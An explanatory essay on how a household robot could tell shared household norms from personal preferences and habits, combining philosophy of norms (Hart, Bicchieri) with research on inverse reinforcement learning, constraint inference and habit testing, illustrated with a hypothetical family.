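# How a household robot can tell shared norms from personal preferences and habits

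## What is the difference between a household norm, a personal preference and a habit?

Much of what a household robot needs to know to do chores, such as tidying rooms or loading the dishwasher, is how the particular people it works for do things, and hardly any household writes this down. The robot can observe regularities, which are things that people in the home do repeatedly. A regularity may come from a rule that everyone there has to follow, from one person's preference, or from a routine that nobody has thought about. Philosophers of law, social scientists and developmental psychologists worked on these distinctions long before robots needed them, because anyone who joins a group, especially a small child, has to tell its rules from its members' quirks.

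In a hypothetical home, Ana and Ben live with their teenage daughter Chloe and a robot. People take off their shoes at the front door. Ana's mug is on the kitchen windowsill. Ben leaves the hall light on when he goes up to bed. These patterns recur nearly every day and would look equally regular in the robot's camera log.

A household norm, such as the one about shoes, is a rule that residents expect everyone it covers to follow and that they treat as grounds for criticism. If Chloe crosses the living room in muddy trainers, Ben tells her off, and she knows the criticism is fair. A personal preference, such as where Ana keeps her mug, is what one person wants for themselves and may change or waive at will. If Ana decides tomorrow that she prefers the shelf, nobody has grounds to object. A habit, such as Ben leaving the light on, is behaviour that a familiar situation triggers through repetition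 and that the person need not want or endorse. Ben walks past the switch every night without touching it. He couldn't tell Ana why if she asked, and he might well wish he had been turning it off.

One person can have a habit, a preference and a norm about the same behavior. For example, Ana takes off her shoes without thinking (habit), likes a clean floor (preference), and would object if Ben kept his shoes on (norm). Only her readiness to object makes the behavior concern other people.

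### Hart on rules and group habits

The classic account of the difference is in *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart was arguing against a theory that reduced law to a population's habit of obeying a sovereign, so he had to explain what a rule has that a habit lacks. He compared a group that goes to the cinema on Saturday nights with a group whose men take off their hats when they enter a church. In both groups, most members usually repeat the behaviour when the occasion arises.

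Hart argued that a group has a habit if its members' behaviour converges, even if nobody minds when one of them acts differently. Where there is a rule, people treat a deviation as a lapse or fault and press anyone who seems about to deviate. They also accept that the deviation is a good reason for criticism, and all but a few hardened offenders accept this when they are the ones criticised. At least some members also regard the behaviour as a standard for the whole group, which Hart called the internal aspect of rules. His example was chess, whose players move the queen in similar ways and also have views about how anyone ought to move it. A group can share a habit without any member holding such views or even noticing the behaviour.

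Taking shoes off at the door is a norm in this household. When Ben complains about Chloe's trainers, she apologises and goes back to the mat, and when a friend visits, she points to the shoe rack as the friend comes in. When Ana snaps at Ben for humming while he makes coffee, she is criticising him too, but he answers that he will hum in his own kitchen, and Chloe sides with him. Ana's complaint expresses a personal preference rather than a household norm because the others don't accept it.

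Two of Hart's clarifications matter for a robot. First, he held that the internal aspect of a rule is an attitude people express in criticism (including self-criticism), in demands, in acknowledging that a demand is fair, and in words such as "ought" and "must", all of which a robot can hear. It is not a feeling of compulsion, because people can accept a rule and feel nothing in particular when they follow it. Second, Hart declined to fix how many members must hold the attitude, and compared the question with how many hairs a man may have and still be bald. A rule can survive a minority who break it and refuse to recognise it. This vagueness is harmless in a nation, but in a household of three a single dissenter is a third of the population, and there may be no sharp answer to whether Chloe is breaking a rule about dishes in bedrooms or her parents merely share a wish.

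For Hart, someone has the habit of reading a newspaper at breakfast if they have done it for a considerable time and are likely to do it again. In the full sense, a habit also has an "unreflective, effortless, engrained character", so he did not count paying taxes as one, however regularly people pay. By this standard, if Chloe takes the bins out every Thursday, but reluctantly and after two reminders, her behaviour is regular but not a habit.

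### Bicchieri on expectations

Hart described how people who share a rule treat one another, while the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri starts from their reasons for following it. She asks whether people would keep up a shared practice regardless of what others did or thought. In *Diagnosing Norms*, Bicchieri (2017) gives the example of umbrellas, which people open when it rains, whatever their neighbours do. She classes this as independent behaviour, along with habits and customs, whereas social norms depend on people's expectations about what others do and think.

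Bicchieri uses "preference" in a technical sense, to mean a disposition to choose something, whether or not the person likes it. Someone who loves chocolate but is allergic to it "prefers" vanilla. So Chloe can prefer to take her shoes off even if she finds it a nuisance. Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on two conditions. The first is an empirical expectation, the belief that most people in their reference network (those whose conduct and opinions matter to them for that choice) follow the rule. The second is a normative expectation, the belief that most of those people think they ought to follow it.

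An earlier and more formal version appears in Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*. Let *R* be a rule, *S* a type of situation and *P* a population. With the notation slightly simplified, *R* is a social norm in *P* if there is a large enough subset *C* of *P*, the conditional followers, such that each member *i* of *C*

- knows that *R* exists and applies in *S*, and
- prefers to conform to *R* in *S*, on condition that *i* believes that enough of *P* conform and that enough of *P* expect *i* to conform. (Some people need to believe, in addition, that the others may punish or reward them.)

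The population actually follows the norm if a large enough subset *F* of *C* believes that these conditions hold, and therefore prefers to conform.

Here *P* is Ana, Ben and Chloe. Bicchieri allows for populations of a few members, and in a small group she would expect *C* to be the whole of *P*. She also requires *S* to be a situation of mixed motives, in which each person can gain by deviating but all do better if all comply. The shoe rule meets this requirement, because anyone who has forgotten the keys would rather run back upstairs with shoes on, but everyone would rather have a clean floor. If Chloe came to think that both her parents had given up on the rule, she would give up too. Where Ana keeps her mug is not a norm, because she would keep it on the windowsill even if she lived alone. Bicchieri uses brushing one's teeth to show why behaviour cannot define a norm, since nearly everyone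 does it every morning but nobody does it because others do.

Because *C* and *F* can differ, a norm can exist by Bicchieri's definition while no one is following it. Suppose builders are in the house for a fortnight, the hall is full of dust, and the whole family keeps its shoes on. If each of them would go back to taking their shoes off as soon as the others did, the norm still exists during that fortnight.

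Some things resemble household norms but don't count as them. *Diagnosing Norms* observes that when friends tell someone she ought to diet, they speak out of concern and would not punish her for eating a slice of cake. This "ought" is prudential, as it is when Ana tells Ben to go easy on the salt. Bicchieri also separates out what she calls descriptive norms, which people follow only because they expect others to. If the whole family calls the spare room "the office", the robot should too, so that people know where it has put the laundry, but no one would reproach a visitor for using another word.

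Theorists disagree about whether anyone has to believe in a norm for it to exist. The lecture notes *Norms-like Patterns* quote Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, who characterise norms by a group's general acceptance of certain normative principles. Bicchieri requires only that people think others hold the principle. In her example, most women in a community privately dislike wearing the veil, but all of them wear it because each assumes that the rest want it. Similarly, Ana, Ben and Chloe may all be tired of their shoes-off rule but keep it for one another's sake. Bicchieri would still call the rule a norm, but on the other account the family is only mistaken about what its members want. A robot should follow the rule in either case, but the possibility of such a mistake is a reason to be slow to enforce a rule that it has never heard anyone defend.

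### Generality and force

Developmental psychologists distinguish two features of a social norm, normative force and generality (Rakoczy and Schmidt, 2013), which a robot could store as separate entries in its memory. A norm applies to any participant in equivalent circumstances, so the same rule can guide one person's action and justify criticism of another's. *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* (Li, Britvan and Tomasello, 2021) describes generality as a norm applying to all members of the group, and force as the members' desire that people follow the norm and their willingness to enforce it.

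Generality and force can vary independently. All three residents might take milk in their coffee without caring whether anyone else does. Ana might insist that Ben, and only Ben, ring when he is going to be late. Neither of them asks this of Chloe, who has her own arrangement.

Neither measure separates the mug from the hall light, though, because each involves one person and no one demands that person keep it up. They differ in whether the person wants the pattern to continue. If the robot moved Ana's mug, she would be a little cross and put it back. If it turned off the hall light, Ben might shrug or thank it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts norms with "episodic or idiosyncratic preferences". That is the right contrast for deciding whether other people are bound, but to serve Ana and Ben well, a robot also has to work out whether each of them wants to keep doing what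 they usually do.

### What a robot has to represent, and how much of it

In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) turned this kind of analysis into a specification for machines. They define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. The first condition is the norm's prevalence, and the second is its normative demand, which is close to what Rakoczy and Schmidt call force. Putting milk in coffee is a common preference because it is widespread but nobody demands it, whereas queuing to order the coffee is a norm. The definition does not require sanctions, since a norm can exist in a community that has never needed them to uphold it. This is a useful correction to a crude reading of Hart when thinking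 about the home. If nobody has ever worn shoes indoors, nobody has ever complained, but the household still has a rule because its members would complain if someone did.

Malle and colleagues list six properties of human norms, including type, context and prevalence. A norm can be a prescription, a prohibition or a permission, and an agent has to know which it is dealing with. Norms also depend on context. When people were asked which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named belonged to only one scene. Prevalence varies too, and among the eight leading norms for a scene, it ranged from 94% for the first to 21% for the eighth. These figures are preliminary, and a family may well agree more than strangers do. Still, the context result suggests that a robot shouldn't assume a rule it learns at the front door also applies on the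 patio.

Demand also comes in degrees, from "suggested" up to "required" and from "frowned upon" up to "forbidden". Malle and colleagues propose storing it as a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 prescribed, with prevalence expressed as a confidence interval around that number. In the example, with invented values, shoes on the living-room carpet might score 0.05, a coat slung over the banister 0.3, and the hall light 0.5, since nobody demands it either way. These degrees are useful when norms conflict. If a pan catches fire while Ben is in the garden and he runs in with his boots on, the robot should treat that as a lesser violation than leaving the fire to burn. Finally, the norms of a context seem to form a network, with a core that most people name early and a periphery that fewer people mention.

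The geographer Denis Wood and the psychologist Robert Beck tried to record every rule of the living room in Wood's family home in Raleigh, North Carolina. *Home rules* (Wood and Beck, 1994) reports 223 rules for the room's seventy objects. They cover safety, behaviour and the treatment of things, and include keeping one's hands off the walls. Their earlier article, *Do's and Don'ts*, first published in 1990, describes the method. Beck went through the objects and asked "What are the rules for the door?", then the couch, then the mantel. He questioned Wood, Wood's sons Randall, aged 11, and Chandler, aged 9, and their mother Ingrid separately. The screen door and the door proper had 23 rules between them.

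One family in which the father is also an author is a limited sample, and a person asked for the rules for the couch will come up with some. Wood and Beck looked for rules that adults say aloud to children, so a household of adults might produce a shorter list. The other three family members also may not accept a rule that one of them states. But even if half of the 223 rules were one parent's wishes, over a hundred would remain for one room. No family will dictate such a list to a robot on the day it arrives, and many of the rules would not come to mind until somebody broke them.

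### What follows from each label

The label determines how the robot should behave towards people other than the one it has been watching. The entries below follow from the definitions.

| | Household norm (shoes off) | Personal preference (Ana's mug) | Habit (Ben's hall light) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the robot holds to it | Everyone in its scope | Nobody | Nobody |
| Guests | Usually in scope | Free to have their own | Not in scope |
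| The robot itself | In scope, in a form that fits its body | Serves it when handling Ana's things | Not in scope |
| Who may waive it | The residents together, or someone whose authority they accept | Ana, at any time, without a reason | Nothing to waive; Ben can simply stop |
| Whether the robot helps to keep it going | Yes | For as long as Ana wants it | Only if Ben asks |

The scope of a stored rule is the set of people to whom it is taken to apply, and it can be unclear even for the simple shoe rule. The robot has no shoes, but if the rule is meant to keep the floor clean, a robot with wheels should wipe them after crossing a wet path. The rule usually covers guests, but families differ on whether it covers plumbers and grandmothers, so the robot has to learn those exceptions along with the rule.

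There should also be a limit on how a robot holds people to a norm. In Hart's account, critics and offenders are fellow members who accept the rule, and it is far from obvious that a robot counts as one. Being subject to a rule does not by itself give anyone the standing to scold others about it. Bicchieri makes a similar distinction with queues. If someone pays the person at the front to let him in ahead of her, everyone behind waits longer and feels free to protest. If the last person in line pays the first to swap places, onlookers may dislike the deal but usually feel they have no right to complain. A robot is nearly always an onlooker, so a sensible default is for it to follow the norm itself, mention the shoe rack to a newcomer as a resident would, and leave reproach to the family.

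A robot that notices Ben has forgotten to leave the light on might turn it on for him, but that would preserve a routine he never chose. It would be just as presumptuous to start turning the light off every night to save electricity. The robot can ask Ben which he wants, and once he answers, it is dealing with a preference rather than a habit.

### Mixed cases

Some norms bind only people in a certain role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* includes this in its definition of a group's norms, which mark out what is appropriate or forbidden "for various members in different situations". In Ana and Ben's kitchen, whoever cooks wipes down the hob afterwards. Ben cooks from Monday to Friday and Ana at weekends, so the robot sees Ben wipe the hob five times a week and could easily conclude that Ben is just tidy. But the rule also applies to Chloe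 the first time she makes pancakes, and to the robot if it makes dinner. A role norm is still general in Rakoczy and Schmidt's sense because it applies to anyone in the role, even if that is only one person on most evenings.

A parent's rule has a different source. Chloe's phone charges in the kitchen overnight because Ana said so. Li and colleagues point out that young children may sometimes meet rules that seem to rest only on an adult's discretion, so a child whose mother wants the bedroom clean may wonder whether everyone expects clean rooms or her mother just likes them that way. Hart distinguished a habit of obeying someone from a rule that their word is to be followed. He imagined a king, Rex, whose subjects obey him out of habit. When Rex dies, that habit gives his son no right to obedience. If the subjects instead accept a rule that the king's word is to be followed and that his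 eldest son succeeds him, the son has a right to obedience from his first order.

The same reasoning applies when Ana goes away for a week and Ben tells Chloe she can keep the phone upstairs on Friday. If the family accepts that either parent decides such things, Ben has suspended the rule, even if he has never mentioned phones before. A robot that has only a record of Chloe doing what Ana tells her can't tell whether Ben may suspend the rule, let alone whether a visiting aunt may. The robot therefore needs to store whose authority a rule of this kind rests on, because that determines who can waive it. Chloe can't waive the rule, although she is the only person it binds. Making a rule also doesn't exempt the person who makes it. Hart saw no reason why a lawgiver should not be bound by his own laws, and if Ana has banned phones at the table, Chloe can criticize her for checking hers.

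Ana can keep her mug wherever she likes, but the household has a norm that nobody else moves it, and Ben would be wrong to use it for paintbrushes. This norm protects Ana's preference. It applies to Ben, Chloe, guests and the robot, but not to Ana, and only she can waive it. It also changes with her preference. If she starts keeping the mug by the kettle, the others must leave it there, and the household doesn't need to agree to the change first. A robot could wrongly conclude that all mugs belong on the windowsill, or remind Ana to put hers back. It could also correctly note that the windowsill is just Ana's preference but miss the norm, and clear the mug away when it needs the space. Bedrooms, desks and favourite chairs probably follow the same pattern in most homes.

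Labels can also go out of date. *Diagnosing Norms* notes that a custom may become a social norm and that a norm may revert to a custom, as with white wedding dresses. Malle and colleagues also observe that demand for a behaviour sometimes stays strong while compliance is already falling. Suppose Chloe takes an evening job, starts coming home at midnight and finds the lit hall a comfort. For some weeks the light is still only Ben's habit, which happens to suit her. Then one night he turns it off. Chloe trips on the stairs and complains, Ben apologises, and Ana says that the last one up should leave it on. The robot's log barely changes, because the light is on at the same hours as before. But the family now expects whoever goes to bed last to leave it on, so when Ben is away, Ana or the robot has to do it.

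## Why does watching one person not settle the question?

Suppose Ben and Chloe are away for the robot's first month, so it sees only Ana. She takes her shoes off at the door on all thirty evenings, and the robot can be fairly confident that she will do it again on the thirty-first. But it still doesn't know whether to ask a visitor to do the same, because Ana's behaviour could come from a household norm, a preference for clean floors, or a habit she has never thought about. Another thirty evenings like these wouldn't help the robot tell which, since they would fit all three explanations equally well.

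### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function, which gives outcomes a numerical score, and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in this form in 2000. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn and to give artificial agents a reward to pursue. They also thought that a reward function often describes behaviour more concisely than a list of what to do in each situation. This makes reward functions attractive for a household robot. If it knew that Ana values a clean floor, it could work out what to do with a dripping umbrella even if it had never seen her carry one.

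Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, give a standard definition. The learner knows the possible states of the world, the available actions, and how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. It also has recordings of what someone did. It looks for a reward function under which those recordings come close to the best possible behaviour. Many versions allow for imperfect choices by assuming that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

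P(a) = e^Q(a) / Σ e^Q(b)

Here Q(a), the action value, is the total reward the person can expect after taking action *a*, and the sum runs over all the actions *b* open to them.

The table applies this to Ana with invented numbers. She loses 1 unit through the effort of taking off her shoes. Under the first hypothesis, she gains 4 units from a clean floor. Under the second, she doesn't mind dirt but loses 4 units if she breaks a rule against shoes indoors.

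| | Ana likes a clean floor | Ana obeys a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Value of taking muddy shoes off | 4 − 1 = 3 | −1 |
| Value of keeping muddy shoes on | 0 | −4 |
| **Chance that she takes muddy shoes off** | **95%** | **95%** |
| Value of taking brand-new shoes off | 4 − 1 = 3 | −1 |
| Value of keeping brand-new shoes on | 4 | −4 |
| **Chance that she takes brand-new shoes off** | **27%** | **95%** |

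With muddy shoes, both values are 4 lower in the second column than in the first. The formula depends only on differences between actions, so the 4 cancels, and observing Ana on more muddy evenings cannot favour either hypothesis. New shoes can distinguish the hypotheses because they leave no dirt. But if Ana takes those off too, she may like being barefoot, and a preference and a rule would again predict the same behaviour.

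### Which rewards behaviour can tell apart

The cancellation in the table is an instance of a general theorem, which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out. Take any reward function r(s, a) for doing action *a* in state *s*, and any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. The altered reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)]

leads to exactly the same behaviour, where s′ is the next state, β is the discount on future rewards and E is the average over what might happen next. Each step pays Ana a bonus for the state she is in and charges her for the one she is about to enter. Over a whole sequence of steps the bonuses and charges cancel, except for an amount fixed by where she started. This ambiguity remains however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reward can also change freely on behaviour that has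 no chance of occurring. If there is no piano in the house, nothing Ana does there reveals where she would want one.

Both theorems concern a fixed environment, so the robot needs to observe behaviour in varied environments rather than repeatedly in the same one. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats every demonstration or piece of feedback as a constraint on what the reward could be, with the environment determining which constraints can be obtained. The 2026 review also cites a 2022 proof that if a learner sees several environments that differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, the reward it learns can guide behaviour in a new environment, even if it has not fully identified the reward.

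A robot that stays in one house sees only a little of this variety, such as when Ana buys new shoes, the carpet is out for cleaning, or a dry summer leaves no mud on the path. It may learn more from one such week than from a year of ordinary evenings, so it should record the circumstances along with its count of what Ana did.

### A reward function has no entry for who else is bound

In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) argue that a learner's reward function does not separate other people's personal preferences from a community's norms, even if the learner uses sophisticated inverse reinforcement learning. An ordinary reward function takes a state and an action and returns a number. Even when perfectly identified, it can represent the context and the action that a norm concerns, but not the community or what its members demand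 of one another.

The omission can change what the robot does. A reward for a clean floor scores the state of the floor, regardless of who dirtied it. A robot that maximised this reward would have a reason to get every visitor to take off their shoes, even though Ana may merely like clean floors and think it rude to ask. The learner would have turned her preference into a demand on everyone, even though it has no way to represent one.

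Engineers can give the learner more structure. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives each norm its own reward function, along with a learned function that activates it in the right context. For example, a privacy norm would apply to a robot entering a bathroom but not a kitchen. This keeps the computation manageable, because it grows only linearly with the number of norms. But the method assumes that the demonstrators are complying with norms. Given demonstrations of Ana putting her mug on the windowsill, it could fit a reward function and a context to that pattern too, and the fit would not show that the "norm" was her own taste.

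Kasenberg and his co-authors simulated a care robot that had to give care if and only if the last signal from a patient was consent. Between signals, the robot had to remember the last one because its description of the present state did not include it. The team generated 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each, ran Ng and Russell's method on them, and repeated this 500 times. In every trial, the resulting behaviour was wrong in 30% to 70% of time steps, and choosing at random between the two possible actions would be wrong in about half.

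Kasenberg and colleagues argue against adding the patient's last signal to the state, because designers who knew which parts of the history to store would practically know the norm already. They prefer norm inference, which searches for a logical formula that the behaviour satisfies, such as "after consent, give care until the patient withdraws it". They did not test it on the consent problem, where they expected the search to be slow. Remembering past signals would not let a robot distinguish norms from preferences anyway, since preferences can depend on those signals too. For example, Ana may want tea every afternoon until she says she has gone off it.

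In the other half of their comparison, the team ran norm inference on demonstrators that followed no norm and only collected random rewards on a 4-by-4 grid. In many of the 50 trials, the formulas it found let an apprentice earn nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. The team counted this in favour of norm inference, since attributing a rule to someone who has none can be a useful way to predict their behaviour. But this is a problem for a household robot, because a program built to look for rules can find them in a person who only has tastes. *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, points out that simple models of behaviour leave out counterfactuals. Whether Ana takes off her shoes because of a rule depends partly on what would happen if she kept them on, which the robot has never seen.

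### What someone gives up

A robot can learn more from behaviour that makes a person's goal harder to reach. Ana comes home with heavy shopping, and the quickest way to the kitchen is straight across the living-room carpet. She puts the bags down, takes off her shoes and picks the bags up again. If the robot knows that she wants the shopping in the kitchen quickly, that goal does not explain the delay. Inverse constraint learning uses such cases to infer what a person avoids despite a benefit.

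The method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) starts with a known reward function and predicts what someone pursuing it would do. It then picks the prohibition that rules out as much of the predicted behaviour as possible without ruling out anything the person did. Suppose the robot predicts that 80% of Ana's trips to the kitchen would cross the carpet in shoes, but she never does so in ten trips. If crossing in shoes is forbidden, the routes that made up the other 20% of predicted trips must account for all of them, so each route becomes five times as probable. Her ten trips together become 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, times as probable. A ban on a route that she would take only 1% of the time makes the same trips 11% more probable.

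This calculation can easily miss a rule against something nobody wants to do. In one of Scobee and Sastry's simulated grids, the method failed to detect a ban on a diagonal move that led away from the goal, because hardly anyone would have made that move anyway. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking across a room, using walks through the empty space to learn the reward. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the floor, but it also marked three squares outside the obstacle as forbidden. If it could choose any set of prohibitions, it would forbid everything the person had not done, so the researchers added one small constraint at a time and stopped early. The method also requires demonstrations with no violations, so if Ana ran back in for her keys with her shoes on just one evening, that would rule out an exceptionless ban.

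Constraints also include more than norms. In Scobee and Sastry's example, a car never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates above 4 m/s² because of its engine. Both limits go into the same set of constraints. Similarly, if Ana never puts the big casserole dish on the top shelf, the method would give the same answer whether Ben had forbidden it or she couldn't reach.

### Why one task is not enough

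If the robot had watched Ana only when she brought in shopping, her detour could be part of that task. Perhaps she sets the bags down because her arms hurt. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 work showing that, for certain kinds of constraint, learning from a single task reduces to inverse reinforcement learning. The learner then has one set of behaviour and one penalty to explain it, and calling the penalty a constraint adds nothing.

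A constraint stays the same when the goal changes from task to task. If Ana also takes her shoes off when the phone is ringing in the kitchen and when she has only come back for an umbrella, sore arms would not explain it. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) built a method on this idea in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. Their motivating example is a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. They tested the method with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could pass through with a penalty. From demonstrations of one route, the learner inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the other routes. Training ten separate learners and pooling their results also failed. A single learner trained on all ten routes together recovered roughly the right maze.

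Kim and colleagues prove a strict theorem in which recovering a constraint exactly takes as many distinct expert behaviours as there are combinations of state and action. In each behaviour, the constraint must also reduce the reward the expert can get. A toy house with 100 states and 5 actions would require 500 behaviours. The researchers consider exact recovery too strong a goal and prove a weaker result, that with enough randomly drawn tasks, a robot can be safe on average in new ones. Their method also requires the reward for each task to be known. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) criticizes constraint learning in general for a similar requirement, that task goals be separated from safety goals in advance. A robot in a home often knows roughly what someone is trying to do, especially if it is helping, but a rough idea may not be enough for it to notice a thirty-second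 detour.

Watching Ana do several tasks separates her standing concerns from her passing goals, but it can't show whether a standing concern is a rule. If she hates grit underfoot, she will hate it whether she is carrying shopping or answering the phone. The learner will then find a constraint that holds across every task, even though she would be free to drop it tomorrow.

The robot can also learn a constraint that is too broad. Qadri's team proved in 2025 that a learner which sees only safe demonstrations can't tell the states that are actually forbidden from the larger set of states in which a violation has become inevitable. In their example, a driver in a forest must not hit trees, and the learner also forbids every position and speed from which that driver could no longer avoid one. Suppose the real rule in Ana's home is "no coffee on the carpet". If she would be sure to spill a mug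 filled to the brim, she never carries one across the room, and the robot learns that full mugs are banned there, even if its own arm is steady enough to carry one safely. The learned rule combines the household's norm with the limits of Ana's hands, and Qadri and colleagues warn that such constraints do not transfer simply from one body to another.

By 2026, researchers were trying to learn constraints and preferences together. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, mixed the paths of two simulated walkers, one who liked grass and one who liked rocks, across a grid with impassable water. From 20 unlabelled paths, their program learned both sets of tastes and marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares that neither walker had visited. If the program's threshold is too low, it forbids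 squares that the walkers merely disliked. It also can't represent a rule that people usually keep but occasionally break, and most household rules are like this. Modelling individual tastes may not have helped much, because the program recovered the forbidden squares almost as well when it could learn only one set of preferences instead of two (a combined accuracy score of 0.89 against 0.91). Measuring how much agreement between different people adds would require more than two walkers on a grid.

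### What people want and how they err

The learner described so far assumes that people do roughly what they want, but Ben leaves the hall light on every night without wanting the hall lit. An inverse reinforcement learner will infer that he values a lit hall, because it has no other way to explain a regular action.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that this problem can't be solved from behaviour alone. They split a person's behaviour into a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which represents how wants turn into actions, including any errors. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p(R)*. Ben may want the light on and act sensibly. He may want it off and have a planner that always produces the opposite of what he wants. Or he may want nothing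 and have a planner that makes him leave lights on. All three versions of Ben behave identically every night in any house, so changing the environment doesn't help here as it did with Ana's shoes.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the robot can't rule out the second and third versions by preferring the simplest explanation. A few extra lines can change a short program for a sensible planner and reward so that the reward is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of its reward. The new program produces the same behaviour and is almost as simple. They concluded that the observer also needs assumptions about how people go wrong, which observation alone can't supply.

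People share many assumptions about how actions relate to desires, which makes this problem more tractable. Someone who sighs and goes back to switch off a light probably didn't want it on. But the sigh is also behaviour, and the robot needs an assumption to read it as regret. Research on habits offers more specific assumptions, describing a particular way in which people's actions differ from what they want and the circumstances in which this happens.

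### Three tests for a habit

The classic laboratory test for habit is to make an outcome worthless and see whether the behaviour continues. Adams (1982), in *Variations in the sensitivity of instrumental responding to reinforcer devaluation*, trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then paired the sugar with a drug that made them ill. Rats with a little training pressed less, but rats with much more training kept pressing even though they no longer wanted the pellets. Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The Pull of the Past*, gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh.

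A robot can test whether an action is a habit without making its outcome less valuable, since outcomes sometimes lose their value on their own. If Ana installs a night-light on the stairs, the hall light no longer helps anyone see the steps. If Ben still leaves the hall light on, he is more likely to be acting out of habit. But the robot has to know which outcome mattered to him. He may have wanted burglars to think that someone was awake, and the night-light doesn't serve that purpose.

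Another test is whether the behaviour stops when the setting changes. In the popcorn study, people with strong habits ate less of the stale popcorn in a meeting room, or when they had to use their non-dominant hand. Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005), in *Changing circumstances, disrupting habits*, followed students who moved to a new university. The students' habits of exercising, reading the paper and watching television tended to survive when the surroundings for those activities stayed similar.

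A household robot will see some changes of setting that it didn't arrange, such as new furniture, a rewired switch, or two weeks in which the family uses the back door. The most useful changes alter the cue for a behaviour but not the reasons for it. If an electrician moves the hall switch to the foot of the stairs and Ben starts turning the light off, he probably left it on before more because of the layout than because he wanted it on. A holiday is much weaker evidence because it can change the reasons too. The family may wear shoes in a rented cottage because their no-shoes rule covers only their own floors, so a behaviour that stops there could have been a norm, a preference or a habit.

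The last test is whether people correct themselves when they notice what they have done. James Reason collected diaries of everyday slips for *Actions Not as Planned* (1979). In one well-known case, a man on his way to get his car out passed through the back porch and put on his gardening boots, though he had no intention of gardening. The robot can observe people correcting such slips without staging anything. If Ben stops halfway up the stairs and comes back down to switch off the light, the robot learns more about whether he meant to leave it on than it did from watching him for the previous month.

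The robot learns less when Ben leaves the light on and doesn't correct himself, because he may approve of the light being on or may never have noticed it. When he does correct himself, the robot learns that leaving the light on fell short of some standard, but not whether that standard was his own wish to save money or a rule he shares with Ana.

Repetition alone is a poor guide to whether an action is a habit. De Wit and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the balance between goals and habits*, reported five failed attempts to make people's actions habitual through extra laboratory training. A robot therefore shouldn't label an action a habit just because it has seen it sixty times. It could run the tests deliberately, by moving a lamp or removing whatever it suspects is the reward, but then it would be experimenting on residents who had not agreed to it. Asking Ben about the light would be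 quicker and more polite.

### When there was little to choose from

Ana drinks from the blue mug five mornings in a row. If the other mugs were in the dishwasher, the robot has learned almost nothing about what she likes. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) model such inferences in *The Child as Econometrician* with the same exponential formula as in the table of shoes. When only one mug is available, the formula gives it a probability of 1 whether or not Ana likes it. Her choice is then equally probable under every hypothesis about her preferences, so it gives the robot no evidence about them.

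Young children also consider the available alternatives when they judge what someone likes. In an experiment that Lucas and his co-authors reanalysed, 3- and 4-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs out of a box, then picked the toy they thought the squirrel liked. When the box held only red discs, the children chose a red disc an average of 0.96 times out of 2. The average rose to 1.29 when half the toys in the box were red discs, and to 1.67 when only 18% were. A robot that logs "Ana took the blue mug" without logging which mugs were clean lacks the information about alternatives that the children used.

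Lucas and colleagues also noticed that the children leaned slightly towards the disc even when the box held nothing else, though the difference was not statistically significant. They suggested that the squirrel could have chosen to take nothing. Ana could likewise have washed another mug or gone without coffee, so people usually have some alternative.

Constraints are easy to miss when they never change. In *The Role of Alternatives in Children's Reasoning about Constrained Choices*, Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2022) showed 133 children aged 5 to 12 a character who had to pick one of two toys when only one was available. Some of the children had first seen two other characters choose freely, while the rest had seen only constrained choices. Those who had seen free choices had about four times the odds of mentioning the constraint when explaining their answer. They were also less likely to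 infer a preference, mainly when the second toy was on a shelf too high to reach.

A robot that has only worked in one home may mistake a lack of alternatives for a shared norm. If the only coat hooks are by the back door, everyone hangs their coats there, and the robot may record this as a rule. It would do better to ask, for each regularity, whether people could have acted differently and how inconvenient that would have been. Knowledge of other homes would help it answer, even though their rules don't apply in this one.

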